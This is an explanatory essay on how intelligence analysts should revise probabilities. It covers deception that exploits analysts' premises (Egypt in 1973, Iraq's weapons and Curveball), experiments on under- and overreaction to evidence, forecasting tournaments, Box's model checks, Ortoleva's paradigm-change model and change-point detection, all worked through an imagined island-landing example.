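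If officers do rely on credibility, they are most likely to underrate anomalous reports, because the credibility rating already depends on the premise. A source's record is the main thing that could support a report nobody expected.

### Deception that fits the premise

By the same arithmetic, a liar gains trust by reporting what the analyst expects. Suppose the supply-office agent reports that the ships are only there for an exercise. The analyst already thought this 95% likely, so trust in the agent rises from 70% to 77%. But if the government controls the agent, it can have the agent say this every week, without sacrificing anything, while it prepares the landing. The reports will also look credible on the NATO scale, since they match established behaviour.

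Heuer claimed that such deception seldom fails, citing Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and in 79% of the cases it exploited what the victim already believed. In every case, the victim had received some warning. The success rate for deception in general is probably lower, because a collection of surprises will include few deceptions that surprised nobody.

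Egypt used the method before it attacked Israel in October 1973. American and Israeli analysts believed that Egypt could not fight until it had rebuilt its air force. The Egyptian government encouraged this belief while planning to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles. Jack Davis recounts the case in an article reprinted in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016).

Once a target trusts a source, even the deceiver may find that trust hard to break. During the Second World War, the British tried to expose one of the German agents they controlled so that the others would look more genuine. The Germans went on believing in him however blatantly he behaved.

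A deceiver can also make dependent reports look independent. Heuer notes that people have more confidence in a small, consistent body of evidence than in a larger one with some contradictions, so a deceiver benefits from controlling as many of the target's channels as possible. Three agents, an intercepted message and a newspaper leak may all indicate that the ships are on exercise. If one office wrote all five reports, they provide no more evidence than one would, and they provide none if the office would have written them whether or not a landing was coming.

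Telling analysts to be more suspicious is a poor remedy. An analyst looking for deception will naturally suspect the reports that don't fit the premise, but if the deception was designed to fit the premise, those reports are the true ones. Whaley found ten cases in which an attacker's detailed plans reached the other side in advance. The victims believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the pattern is what one would expect if victims judged the plans by how well they matched their own ideas.

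Suspicion can produce false alarms too. In November 1977 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt announced he was willing to visit Jerusalem. Israeli military intelligence judged that this was most likely a trick to cover preparations for an attack, but Sadat made the visit. Heuer points out that an analyst who adopts a theory of deception can make almost any evidence fit it, including evidence against it, and so may never find a reason to abandon it.

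### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, examined the failure in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

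The premise was that Saddam Hussein still had forbidden weapons and was hiding them. An analyst in 2002 had good reason to start with a high prior. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a nuclear programme much further along than American analysts had thought, and Iraq admitted to making biological weapons only in 1995, after years of denial.

The most detailed new evidence on biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described factories mounted on trucks. German intelligence questioned him and would not give the Americans regular access. American military intelligence circulated about a hundred reports from him without checking his reliability. The Silberman-Robb commission found that nearly everything the agencies believed about the mobile factories came from him, and that he had made it up.

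A hundred reports from one person can be consistent and detailed, but they are not independent of one another. Some of the apparent confirmation came from another defector who had also described mobile laboratories, but military intelligence had concluded by May 2002 that he was a fabricator. Nobody withdrew his report, and the October estimate relied on it.

One check did contradict Curveball. He had described trucks driving in and out of a particular building, but satellite photographs showed a wall in the way. Analysts supposed that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. They changed a side assumption and kept the premise that Iraq was hiding weapons, which made the explanation plausible because a government that hides weapons might well hide a doorway. But a source who had invented the factory would also get the building wrong, so the photographs should have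 made analysts trust Curveball somewhat less.

The nuclear judgement relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes, made of a strong alloy to exact dimensions. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's analysts agreed. For years Iraq had built artillery rockets from tubes of the same alloy and size, and the new tubes turned out to be for rockets too.

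Even without knowing whether Iraq had a centrifuge programme, an analyst could have asked how likely the purchase would be if it had none. A country that already made these rockets would probably want more tubes with or without a programme, so the likelihood ratio was not far above 1. The secrecy of the purchase added little evidence, because international sanctions gave Iraq a reason to hide purchases for ordinary weapons too.

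The commission criticised analysts for attributing the lack of evidence of weapons to Iraqi concealment, and for in effect demanding proof that Iraq had none. Concealment was a sensible explanation, given Iraq's record, but failed searches should still lower an analyst's confidence that the weapons exist. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that they exist, and thinks they are hidden so well that any one search would miss them 80% of the time. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and lowers the probability only to 88%. After ten independent failures, it should be about 49%. If one method of hiding would defeat every search, the failures are not independent, and the probability should still fall, but by less. Good concealment can bring the likelihood ratio of an empty search close to 1 but never above it, so finding nothing is not evidence that the weapons are there.

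The commission concluded that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Robert Jervis, who had earlier studied the CIA's record on Iran, argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that better analysis of the same evidence would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it. Without Curveball and the tubes, analysts would still have known Iraq's history of deceit, and they would still have had to explain why it obstructed inspectors if it had nothing to hide. One explanation that emerged later, that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, would have sounded far-fetched in 2002.

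Like Smith's criticism of the Cuba estimate, this one would stand even if the Iraq estimate had proved right, because the claims about mobile factories would still have rested on one man's unchecked account. Jervis doubted that a more cautious estimate would have prevented the war, since the leaders who chose to fight had other reasons for believing in the weapons. But a more cautious estimate would have given the agencies more reason to reexamine their conclusions when United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November. By March 2003 the inspectors had visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles, and the agencies had not revised the estimate.

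## How far forecasters move their probabilities

Under Bayes' rule, the island analyst should move from 10% to 31% after the dockworker's report. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people move as far as the rule requires, and in most of their experiments people moved less.

### Conservatism

Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, studied the problem for the US Air Force. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes a simple test he ran with Lawrence Phillips. Some bags held mostly blue poker chips and others mostly red, in matching proportions such as 60–40 and 40–60. The experimenters picked a bag at random, drew chips from it, and asked after each draw how probable it was that the bag was mostly blue. When they had drawn 25 more blue chips than red, the right answer was above 99.99%, but people said 80–90%.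 With 60–40 bags, an excess of four or five blue chips would be enough to justify 80–90%. In a harder task with four hypotheses, people said 50–75% when the right answer was 95%.

Edwards called this conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, an essay first published in 1968, he estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should. At that rate, the dockworker's report would raise the estimated chance of a landing to only between 13% and 18%. Edwards thought that people understand each piece of evidence well enough but go wrong mainly when they combine the pieces.

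If so, people should judge the items one at a time and let a computer combine their judgements. Edwards tried this in a simulated Pentagon warning centre, set in an imagined 1975. His 34 students had passed a hard exam on the imagined world's politics and sensors. In each session they read 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites, and judged how likely each of five possible wars was relative to continued peace. One group gave likelihood ratios for each report, and a computer multiplied them. The other groups kept their own running odds or probabilities, or set a fair price for insurance against each war. By Edwards's measure, the computer-aided system was at least twice as efficient as the next best, meaning that it needed less information to reach the same diagnosis.

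The simulation had no right answer, though, because scriptwriters made up the reports. A system that shifts its probabilities further on the same reports may be drawing more information from them or may be overreacting. In a smaller experiment where Edwards could calculate the right answer, the computer-aided estimates were fairly close to it, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

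Edwards also asked whether the people estimating likelihood ratios should see the system's current estimate. He suspected that if they did, they would follow its trend and pay less attention to the new report, and a further experiment supported hiding the estimate. An office could do the same by asking a colleague who has not seen the current estimate to rate the dockworker's report.

*Bayes Theorem for Analysis*, a CIA article, describes the same division of labour for intelligence work. The analyst judges how much more likely a troop deployment would be if war were coming, and a machine calculates the new probability of war. The CIA tried a version of this in 1969, after several intelligence officers had warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Charles Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how six senior analysts began with probabilities ranging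 from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new probability and also estimated how likely the week's events, such as the absence of a call-up of Soviet reserves, would have been if an attack were coming and if it were not.

Five of the six analysts consistently stated a higher probability of attack than Bayes' rule gave from their own likelihoods. No attack came, so the calculated probabilities were closer to the truth. Judged by the likelihoods they had given, these analysts responded too little to reassuring news.

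One peaceful month cannot show that the method forecasts better, and Fisk did not claim that it does. He also found it hard to make the listed events independent, and counting the same reassuring news twice would have pushed the calculated figures too low. He saw more value in the method's record of each analyst's judgments. It showed colleagues that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant while another had taken it as strong evidence against war.

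### Weak and strong evidence

Most of the laboratory evidence for conservatism comes from fairly strong signals. Earlier experiments that gave people a single signal of this kind used ones that pointed the right way at least 60% of the time. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested a wider range. They told 500 people that a computer had chosen one of two decks with equal probability, such as a green deck with more spades or a purple deck with more diamonds. After seeing one card, participants gave the probability that it came from each deck. The share of the more common suit ranged from just over 50% to about 95%.

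Almost everyone moved their probabilities in the right direction, but people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative as they were. People overreacted when the more common suit made up less than about 64% of the deck, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and underreacted when it made up more.

If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people on average behaved as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. Applying that curve to the island, with a starting probability of 10%, gives these figures:

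| Likelihood ratio of the report | Correct new probability | Probability if people react as in the card experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% |
| 19 | 68% | 45% |

The overreaction to one weak report is tiny, but it can build up. Twenty independent rumours with a ratio of 1.1 each should raise the chance of a landing to 43%. An analyst who overreacted to each of them in turn would reach 68%, which a single report with a ratio of 19 would justify. The same analyst would reach only 45% after seeing that one strong report. The build-up depends on revising after every rumour, because people who see several signals together react less than they do to one signal of the same total strength.

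Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they lean towards a moderate reaction. The theory does not cover signals that people ignore or reports whose direction is unclear. Unclear reports matter in intelligence because many are as ambiguous as the one about the field hospital at the port.

The researchers found the same pattern in basketball as in card games. They told 500 basketball fans a team's true chance of winning from a given position, then whether the next shots went in. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight, and gave fourth-quarter shots, which are much stronger evidence of who will win, less than two-thirds of the correct weight.

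In real markets nobody knows the correct probability, so the researchers used a property of Bayesian forecasts. A probability *p* has uncertainty *p*(1 − *p*), which falls to zero once the answer is known. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in the forecast should on average add up to the uncertainty removed. A 10% forecast starts with an uncertainty of 0.09. If it goes to 30%, back to 10%, to 30% again and then to 0%, its squared changes add up to 0.21. That can happen once through bad luck, but a forecaster whose squared changes exceed the uncertainty removed over a whole record is overreacting. In prices from about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of stock-index options, the researchers found too much movement when the outcome was a long time away. Near the end the excess disappeared or reversed.

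How far people move also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden state but overreacted when revising a forecast of an outcome. An analyst might therefore adjust a probability too little when judging whether a government is willing to fight, and too much when forecasting whether its ships will sail next month. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note a similar split in the wider literature, where surveys of economic forecasters mostly show overreaction and inference experiments mostly show underreaction. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, offer a model based on limited attention and processing capacity, which predicts overreaction in complex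 settings. An instruction to "update more" would therefore improve some reports and make others worse.

### Experts whose forecasts failed

Unlike card players with the green deck, country experts may have their reputations tied to a view they have defended for years. In work collected in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked such experts to state in advance how confident they were in their own view of a country, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Once the outcome was known, he could compare how far they changed their confidence with how far their own estimates implied they should.

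Suppose the island analyst is 80% sure that the government is cautious, and puts the chance of a landing in the next three months at 10% if it is cautious and 40% if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a landing is then one quarter for caution, so a landing should cut the analyst's confidence from 80% to 50%. Three months without a landing should raise it to about 86%. An analyst who has written these numbers down cannot easily decide after a landing that it was irrelevant to the premise.

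Tetlock found that experts readily took credit when events went their way, but that those whose forecasts failed moved much less than they had committed themselves to. Experts who relied on one big idea resisted more than those who drew on several. They defended their views in recognisable ways:

- The predicted event almost happened.
- Only the timing was wrong, and the event is still coming.
- An outside shock upset a forecast that was otherwise sound.
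- The conditions attached to the forecast were never met.
- The forecast was the right mistake to make, because the opposite error would have been worse.

Experts whose forecasts fail sometimes say that they were almost right, and this can be true. Quebec's voters rejected separation from Canada in 1995 by little more than a percentage point, so someone who had forecast a break-up could fairly say that it nearly happened. But if a close result helps to excuse a wrong forecast, it should also count against a correct one. Experts who forecast correctly seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong, which suggests that many of those who had been wrong were using the argument selectively.

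The timing defence can reduce an update but cannot cancel it. Suppose an analyst is 50% sure that the government has decided to land, and 80% sure that, if it has, the landing will come within three months. If three months pass without a landing, the probability that the government has decided to land should fall from 50% to 17%. If the analyst had been only 50% sure of the timing, it should still fall to 33%. To stay at 50%, the analyst would have to believe that a landing in those three months had been impossible all along. The last defence does not change the probability, because it concerns the consequences of an error. A government may be wise to prepare for a landing even if the chance of one is only 10%.

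### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 of the project's forecasters answered 481 questions about world affairs. They measured how often and by how much each person changed their forecasts on one set of questions, and compared this with the person's accuracy on a different set.

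The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, counting the first, and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. Forecasters who made small, frequent changes did best, with a Brier score of about 0.15 on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Those who made large, infrequent changes scored about 0.22. Superforecasters, the top 2% each season, made an average of about five forecasts per question after they were selected and moved by 11 points at a time.

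Small steps were mostly a sign of a good first forecast, which leaves less to correct. How often forecasters updated was unrelated to the quality of their first forecast but was the best predictor of the quality of their last one, as one would expect if frequent updaters were picking up new information. Actively re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, even though it took effort.

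Deliberately moving less would not have helped most of the forecasters that Atanasov and colleagues studied. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if everyone had made updates 30% smaller, the final forecasts got worse by up to 4%. Updates 20–30% larger would have improved them by about 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger updates and 25% from smaller ones, so on this measure the group underreacted slightly.

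Yet by the test based on squared changes, the same forecasters moved too much on average, and only those who took small steps came close to the right amount. The two results could both be true if people swing back and forth on minor news and then move too little when the answer becomes clear. That would match the pattern in the card experiment, but the tournament data cannot confirm it because nobody measured the strength of each piece of news.

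The best causal evidence comes from training, which the project assigned at random. About an hour of instruction improved accuracy by roughly 8–10%, and trained forecasters made 12% smaller updates. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several sources, but it did not tell them to make small updates. Both techniques keep one striking report from dominating a forecast.

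### Sudden news and changed premises

Small steps suit questions on which nothing dramatic happens. Most tournament questions were of this kind, since in 73% of them timing mattered and the status quo held until the deadline. On such a question, the right forecast falls gradually towards zero. If a landing within 90 days has a 10% chance, spread evenly over the period, the chance after 45 quiet days is about 5%. The estimate should jump in the one case in ten that ends in a landing, but a forecaster who never makes large changes will still look excellent in the other nine.

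In an appendix to the tournament study, small steps clearly predicted accuracy on questions where timing mattered and nothing changed. On the other questions, the link was about a third as strong and not statistically significant. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of these other questions to be included, so small steps may still help there, but the evidence is much weaker. Atanasov and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to settings such as drug trials, where news is rare but highly informative. They doubt that sudden political change would overturn the findings, since the questions covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis.

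Forecasters rarely have to give up a premise, even on a volatile question. The median question closed after 81 days, and a forecaster could lower the odds on a Greek default every week without reconsidering how the eurozone works. When a premise does fail, a large step is correct. A forecaster might be 90% sure that the island's neighbour faces a cautious government, and put the chance of a landing at 10% if the government is cautious and 40% if it is not. The overall estimate is then 13%. Given proof that the government is willing to fight, the forecaster should raise the estimate to 40% at once, even if the proof has nothing to do with the ships.

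Tests of AI forecasters can also fail to recognize when a model is right to drop a premise. Nobody knows the correct probability on the day news arrives, so researchers can compare a language model's revision with the average revision of human forecasters. That average is a sensible standard for routine news. But a model that matched it would share any tendency of the human forecasters to revise too little, and a model that rightly dropped a premise before they did would score poorly.

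Careful updating also cannot supply a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Edwards acknowledged this limit in his computer-aided system, which could only divide probability among the possibilities that people gave it. His students' list of wars included "some other major conflict", which he used to cover a revolution in Europe and two wars that nobody had mentioned to them, so reports of those events could count toward that entry. If an analyst's list contains only an exercise and a landing, a report that fits neither has no entry to count toward.

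## When a surprise should change the premise

If the true explanation is missing from an analyst's list of hypotheses, the listed ones still share all the probability, so the least bad of them can look almost certain.

In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, the statistician George Box (1982) describes an investigator who, after seeing the data, assigns three models probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The third looks safe to adopt. But if there were a fourth model that nobody had considered, and it were a thousand times more probable given the data than the other three together, including it would give it a probability of 99.9% and reduce the third's to about 0.1%. The investigator can't see this from the first calculation, because it compares the three models only with each other.

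A catch-all entry, like the one on Edwards's list of wars, helps only partly. Unless analysts describe what "something else" might be, they can't say how likely a report would be under it, so they have no likelihood ratio. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising a model fall outside the theory that equates rational learning with Bayesian updating. In their view, that theory has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking whether any of them fits.

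### Checking the whole model

Box thought that scientists need two kinds of inference. In estimation, they take a model as true for the moment and update within it. In criticism, they ask whether the data could plausibly have come from that model at all. His check for the second task, which he had also treated in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), works as follows:

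1. Before the data arrive, use the whole model, including the prior, to calculate the probability of every possible result.
2. When the actual result arrives, add up the probabilities of all the results that were no more likely than this one.
3. If the total is very small, doubt the model.

In Box's example, someone expects about 20% of trials to succeed, roughly as firmly as if they had already seen 4 successes in 20 trials. They then run ten trials. Three successes would be ordinary, but eight would be surprising, because the model gives results at least that improbable a total probability of only 0.13%. After eight successes, Bayes' rule would still give a new estimate of 40%. That matches neither the 20% the person believed nor the 80% they saw, and the updating would not reveal the conflict. If the prior had been much firmer, the estimate would have stayed near 20% whatever happened.

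Six ships can tie up in 720 equally likely orders. Whichever order appears, the probabilities of all the orders no more likely than that one add up to 100%, so there is no surprise to explain.

The total is the probability of a result at least this surprising if the whole model is right, though it is easy to misread as the probability that the premise is true. A premise with a strong record can remain credible after a result with a total of 2%. An office that checks 50 unrelated series every month will find, on average, one total below 2% each month even if all its premises are correct. When a total is too small to accept, the check does not identify which part of the model is wrong.

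### Choosing a new premise

The economist Pietro Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010) describes an agent who responds differently to ordinary news and shocking news. His example is an investor who relies on an economic model in which a financial crisis is possible but very unlikely. When a crisis comes, the investor may decide that it was the wrong model to begin with, instead of only updating their beliefs within it.

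Ortoleva's agent assigns a probability to each of several possible premises, adopts the most probable one, and reasons as if it were true. When news arrives, the agent checks how probable that news was under the adopted premise. If the probability is above a set threshold, the agent keeps the premise and updates by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the agent goes back to the full set of premises, uses the news to update their probabilities, and adopts the one that is now most probable.

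Suppose the island analyst gives 90% to the premise that the government is cautious and 10% to the premise that it is willing to fight, and sets the threshold at 5%. The navy then requisitions the country's car ferries. The analyst thinks a cautious government would do this 2% of the time and one willing to fight would do it 30% of the time. Since 2% is below the threshold, the analyst compares 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 with 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030. The second premise now has a probability of about 63%, so the analyst adopts it. If a government willing to fight would requisition ferries only 10% of the time, the comparison would be 0.018 to 0.010, and the analyst would keep the first premise even though 2% is still below the threshold.

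An analyst who could consider every premise at once would not need the threshold, because ordinary updating would give the same 63%. The rule suits an office that works from one premise at a time, as Kent's did over Cuba. Ortoleva offers it mainly as a model of how people behave, partly to explain evidence that they overreact to news they had thought very unlikely. It therefore does not show that any particular threshold is wise.

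An agent who drops a model because it failed a test breaks Bayes' rule. In theory, someone could then offer the agent a set of bets that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2010) shows that this loss is small if the agent changes models only rarely. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that when the true model isn't among those the agent considers, some ways of breaking the rule do better than following it.

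Ortoleva's agent still needs the right premise to be in the set. When an analyst thinks of a new one, a simple way to make room for it is "reverse Bayesianism", which shrinks the old probabilities but keeps their ratio. If the list was 90% exercise and 10% landing, and the analyst now gives 20% to an evacuation of citizens from the island, the other two become 72% and 8%. Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that people did not systematically depart from this pattern when the new situation still contained elements of the old one, but that their behaviour differed when a regime change was possible. Keeping the ratio makes sense only if the discovery has no bearing on the older hypotheses. If the analyst thought of an evacuation because the ships were loading blankets, the blankets may also bear on whether this is an exercise.

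### Dividing the blame

The dockworker's report of live ammunition conflicts with believing both that the government is cautious and that the dockworker can recognise live rounds, so at least one of these beliefs is probably wrong. The philosopher Pierre Duhem noticed that physicists are always in this position, because an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together and does not show which one to change.

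The psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses probability to divide the blame. Let *p* be the probability of the premise before the report, and *s* the probability of the side assumption if the premise is true. In the simplest case, the two beliefs together rule out the report, and every other combination predicts it with certainty. The new probability of the premise is then

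*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the government is cautious and, separately, 70% sure that the dockworker can recognise live rounds. After the report, confidence in the premise falls to 73% and confidence in the dockworker to 19%. Confidence in the dockworker should fall further, because the analyst had better grounds for trusting the premise. If the analyst had been 95% sure of the dockworker, confidence in the premise would have fallen to 31% and confidence in the dockworker only to 66%.

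Gershman concludes that keeping a belief despite contrary evidence is not in itself a sign of irrationality. He leaves open whether people reason this way, and notes that wishful thinking could produce much of the same behaviour.

His formula also favors the premise, because it assumes that the report was certain to arrive if the side assumption is false. A dockworker who cannot tell one round from another might report nothing. If such a dockworker would report live ammunition only one time in five, whatever the navy was loading, the premise falls from 90% to 42%, compared with 73% in the first calculation. An excuse must have been plausible beforehand and must also make the report likely.

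### When protecting a premise becomes evasion

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that its orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the difference. They kept their premise, Newton's theory, and changed a side assumption about the number of planets. Astronomers found the predicted planet, Neptune, a year later.

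Le Verrier then tried the same approach on Mercury, whose orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it, but it did not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without another planet, so this time the premise, Newton's theory of gravity, was wrong.

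Vulcan was a reasonable idea when Le Verrier proposed it, especially after his success with Neptune, and it could be tested because a planet should be visible through a telescope. Protecting the premise became unreasonable only as searches went on without a confirmed sighting. Similarly, an analyst who thinks the dockworker made a mistake can ask a second person to look at the crates, and is avoiding the question if they would not accept any check of that explanation.

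Scientists have sometimes settled such disputes by testing the side assumption directly. In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments in which assistants watched a screen for flashes from charged particles. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes that Rutherford's did not see. James Chadwick, a colleague of Rutherford's, found that Pettersson's assistants reported flashes at the same rate even when no particles could reach the screen. This discredited their observations regardless of whether Rutherford liked the result.

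An analyst who doubts a source must also doubt its welcome reports. Gershman discusses an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Both groups became more confident of their view. This can be consistent with Bayes' rule if readers already suspect that researchers slant their results towards a particular conclusion. But an analyst who decides that the dockworker can't recognise live rounds must also stop relying on the dockworker's earlier, reassuring report that the ships were carrying practice rounds.

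A premise that needs a new excuse for every anomaly should become less probable each time. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that a government is cautious, and then three anomalies arrive. Each is certain to appear if the government is willing to fight. If it is cautious, each requires a separate excuse that has a 30% chance of being true. The probability that the government is cautious falls to 73%, then 45%, then 20%. If one mistake could explain all three anomalies, for instance because the same dockworker reported them, the probability falls only to 73%.

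### One bad month or a lasting change

When a premise concerns a rate or trend, the analyst must decide whether a surprise is an outlier or a sign that the rate or trend itself has changed. A single AI result far above the trend could be either.

Suppose the government's coastguard patrol boats have entered the disputed waters around the island four times a month on average. The premise is that this rate still holds. The analyst gives a 2% prior to the alternative that the government has begun a lasting pressure campaign and the average is now eight. The analyst models the monthly counts with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for events that happen independently at a steady average rate.

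For a month with *k* incidents, the likelihood ratio in favour of the campaign is 2^*k* × e^−4, or 2^*k* divided by about 54.6. Six or more incidents in a month are therefore evidence for the campaign, and five or fewer are evidence for the premise. By Box's check, a result as surprising as nine incidents has a probability of about 2% under the premise, so it should happen about once every four years. The likelihood ratio for a month with nine incidents is 9.4, which raises the probability of a campaign from 2% to 16%, so the premise is still much more likely.

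If the analyst instead sees seven, nine and eight incidents in three months in a row, the ratios are 2.3, 9.4 and 4.7. Together they multiply the odds by 103 and raise the probability of a campaign to 68%. Only one of the three months is unusual on its own, but if the premise is true, the chance of a total of 24 or more is only about one in 700.

A third explanation is a single surge, such as a fishing dispute that doubles the average for only one month. Suppose the analyst gives this explanation a 10% prior and lowers the premise's prior by 10 percentage points to match. When there are three months to explain, the analyst treats the surge as equally likely to have come in any one of them.

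| Incidents | Campaign, without the surge hypothesis | Campaign, with it | Single surge | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in one month | 16% | 9% | 47% | 44% |
| 7, 9 and 8 in three months | 68% | 59% | 16% | 25% |

The first high month is equally likely under a surge or a campaign, so it cannot distinguish them, and most of the added probability goes to the surge because it had the higher prior. The next month's count can distinguish them. If the month of nine is followed by a month of four, the probability of a campaign drops from 9% to about 3%. If it is followed by another nine, the probability rises to 49%. After one surprising month, an analyst who can wait will often learn more from the next count than from arguing further about the last one.

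The calculation also depends on side assumptions. If one confrontation tends to provoke another, incidents cluster, high monthly counts are more common than the Poisson distribution predicts, and all these ratios are too large. The coastguard's rivals may also have started to record minor approaches that they used to ignore. Reported incidents would then show a lasting rise even if the government's behaviour had not changed, and further monthly counts would not reveal the cause. The analyst would have to find out how the people who compile the figures define an incident.

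### Watching for a change that could come at any time

In this example, the alternative began at the same time as the data, but a real campaign could begin in any month. An analyst who compares "always four" with "always eight" can therefore miss a campaign that started recently. Each month with four incidents divides the odds of "always eight" by about 3.4. After two quiet years, those odds would be so small that a dozen months like the three above would still not make a campaign more likely than not. But quiet years are weak evidence about whether a campaign started last month.

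The cumulative-sum method, which engineers use to monitor factories, solves this by resetting the running total to zero whenever it would become negative. Each month the analyst adds the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the total. A month of four incidents contributes −1.2, so the total stays at or near zero during quiet periods. Starting from zero, months of seven, nine and eight incidents bring it to 0.9, 3.1 and 4.6. An alarm set at 4 goes off in the third month. A higher setting gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

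A Bayesian change-point method instead gives the change some chance of happening each month. If that chance is *q*, the odds that a change has already happened become

new odds = likelihood ratio × (old odds + *q*) / (1 − *q*)

With a *q* of 2% and no campaign at the start, the probability of a campaign rises to 5%, 39% and then 76% over the three months. The last figure is higher than the earlier 68% because the campaign may have begun in the second or third month. A long run of months with four incidents lowers the probability to just under 1% and keeps it there, so the analyst never becomes too certain to notice a change.

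Once a change looks likely, older data should count for less. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes a model that applies this rule to numbers between 0 and 300. The model estimates the chance that the average has just jumped to a random new value by comparing how likely the latest number would be with and without a jump. Suppose the forecast is 100, results normally vary with a standard deviation of 10, and the chance of a jump is 10%. A result of 105 then implies a 1% chance that the average has jumped, a result of 130 implies 46%, and a result of 140 implies 97%. The model adjusts its forecast as usual after a result of 105, but after 140 it almost entirely replaces the old average with the new result.

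### How well people detect changes

Companies make both kinds of mistake. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, recall that the American bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its market lead. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese firms moving to an X-ray method of making computer chips and shifted substantial resources to follow them, but the industry did not change in the way Xerox expected.

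Massey and Wu studied such errors using two urns, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue, so that they could calculate the right answer. Each sequence of ten draws began with the mostly red urn, and before each draw there was a fixed chance of a permanent switch to the mostly blue one. The researchers told participants the chance of a switch (between 2% and 20% per draw) and the color split in each urn (from 60–40 to 90–10).

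Two blue balls in a row should put the probability of a switch at only 17% if switches have a 5% chance and the urns are 60–40, but at 92% if switches have a 10% chance and the urns are 90–10. Massey and Wu expected people to react mainly to the balls and too little to the system that produced them, a tendency they called system neglect.

In the first experiment, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. They reacted too little to blue balls in 11 of the 12 combinations of settings, and they underreacted most when switches were common and the urns were very different. A second experiment matched the sequences to the settings so that the right answer after the sixth ball was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. People's estimates were still too high when the balls suggested a switch but the settings did not, and too low in the opposite case.

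In a third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. When switches were common and the urns were very different, they waited on average until the true probability of a switch was 90%. When switches were rare and the urns were similar, they predicted blue when that probability was only 11%. Some of those early predictions may not reflect a belief in a switch, since people who know that an urn is 40% blue sometimes guess blue for variety. But the first two experiments avoided this problem by asking for probabilities, and they found the same pattern.

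Analysts are likely to revise their premises too slowly where change is common and the evidence is good, and too quickly where change is rare and the evidence is poor. They would probably do better if they wrote down how often such changes have happened before and how often the source has been wrong.

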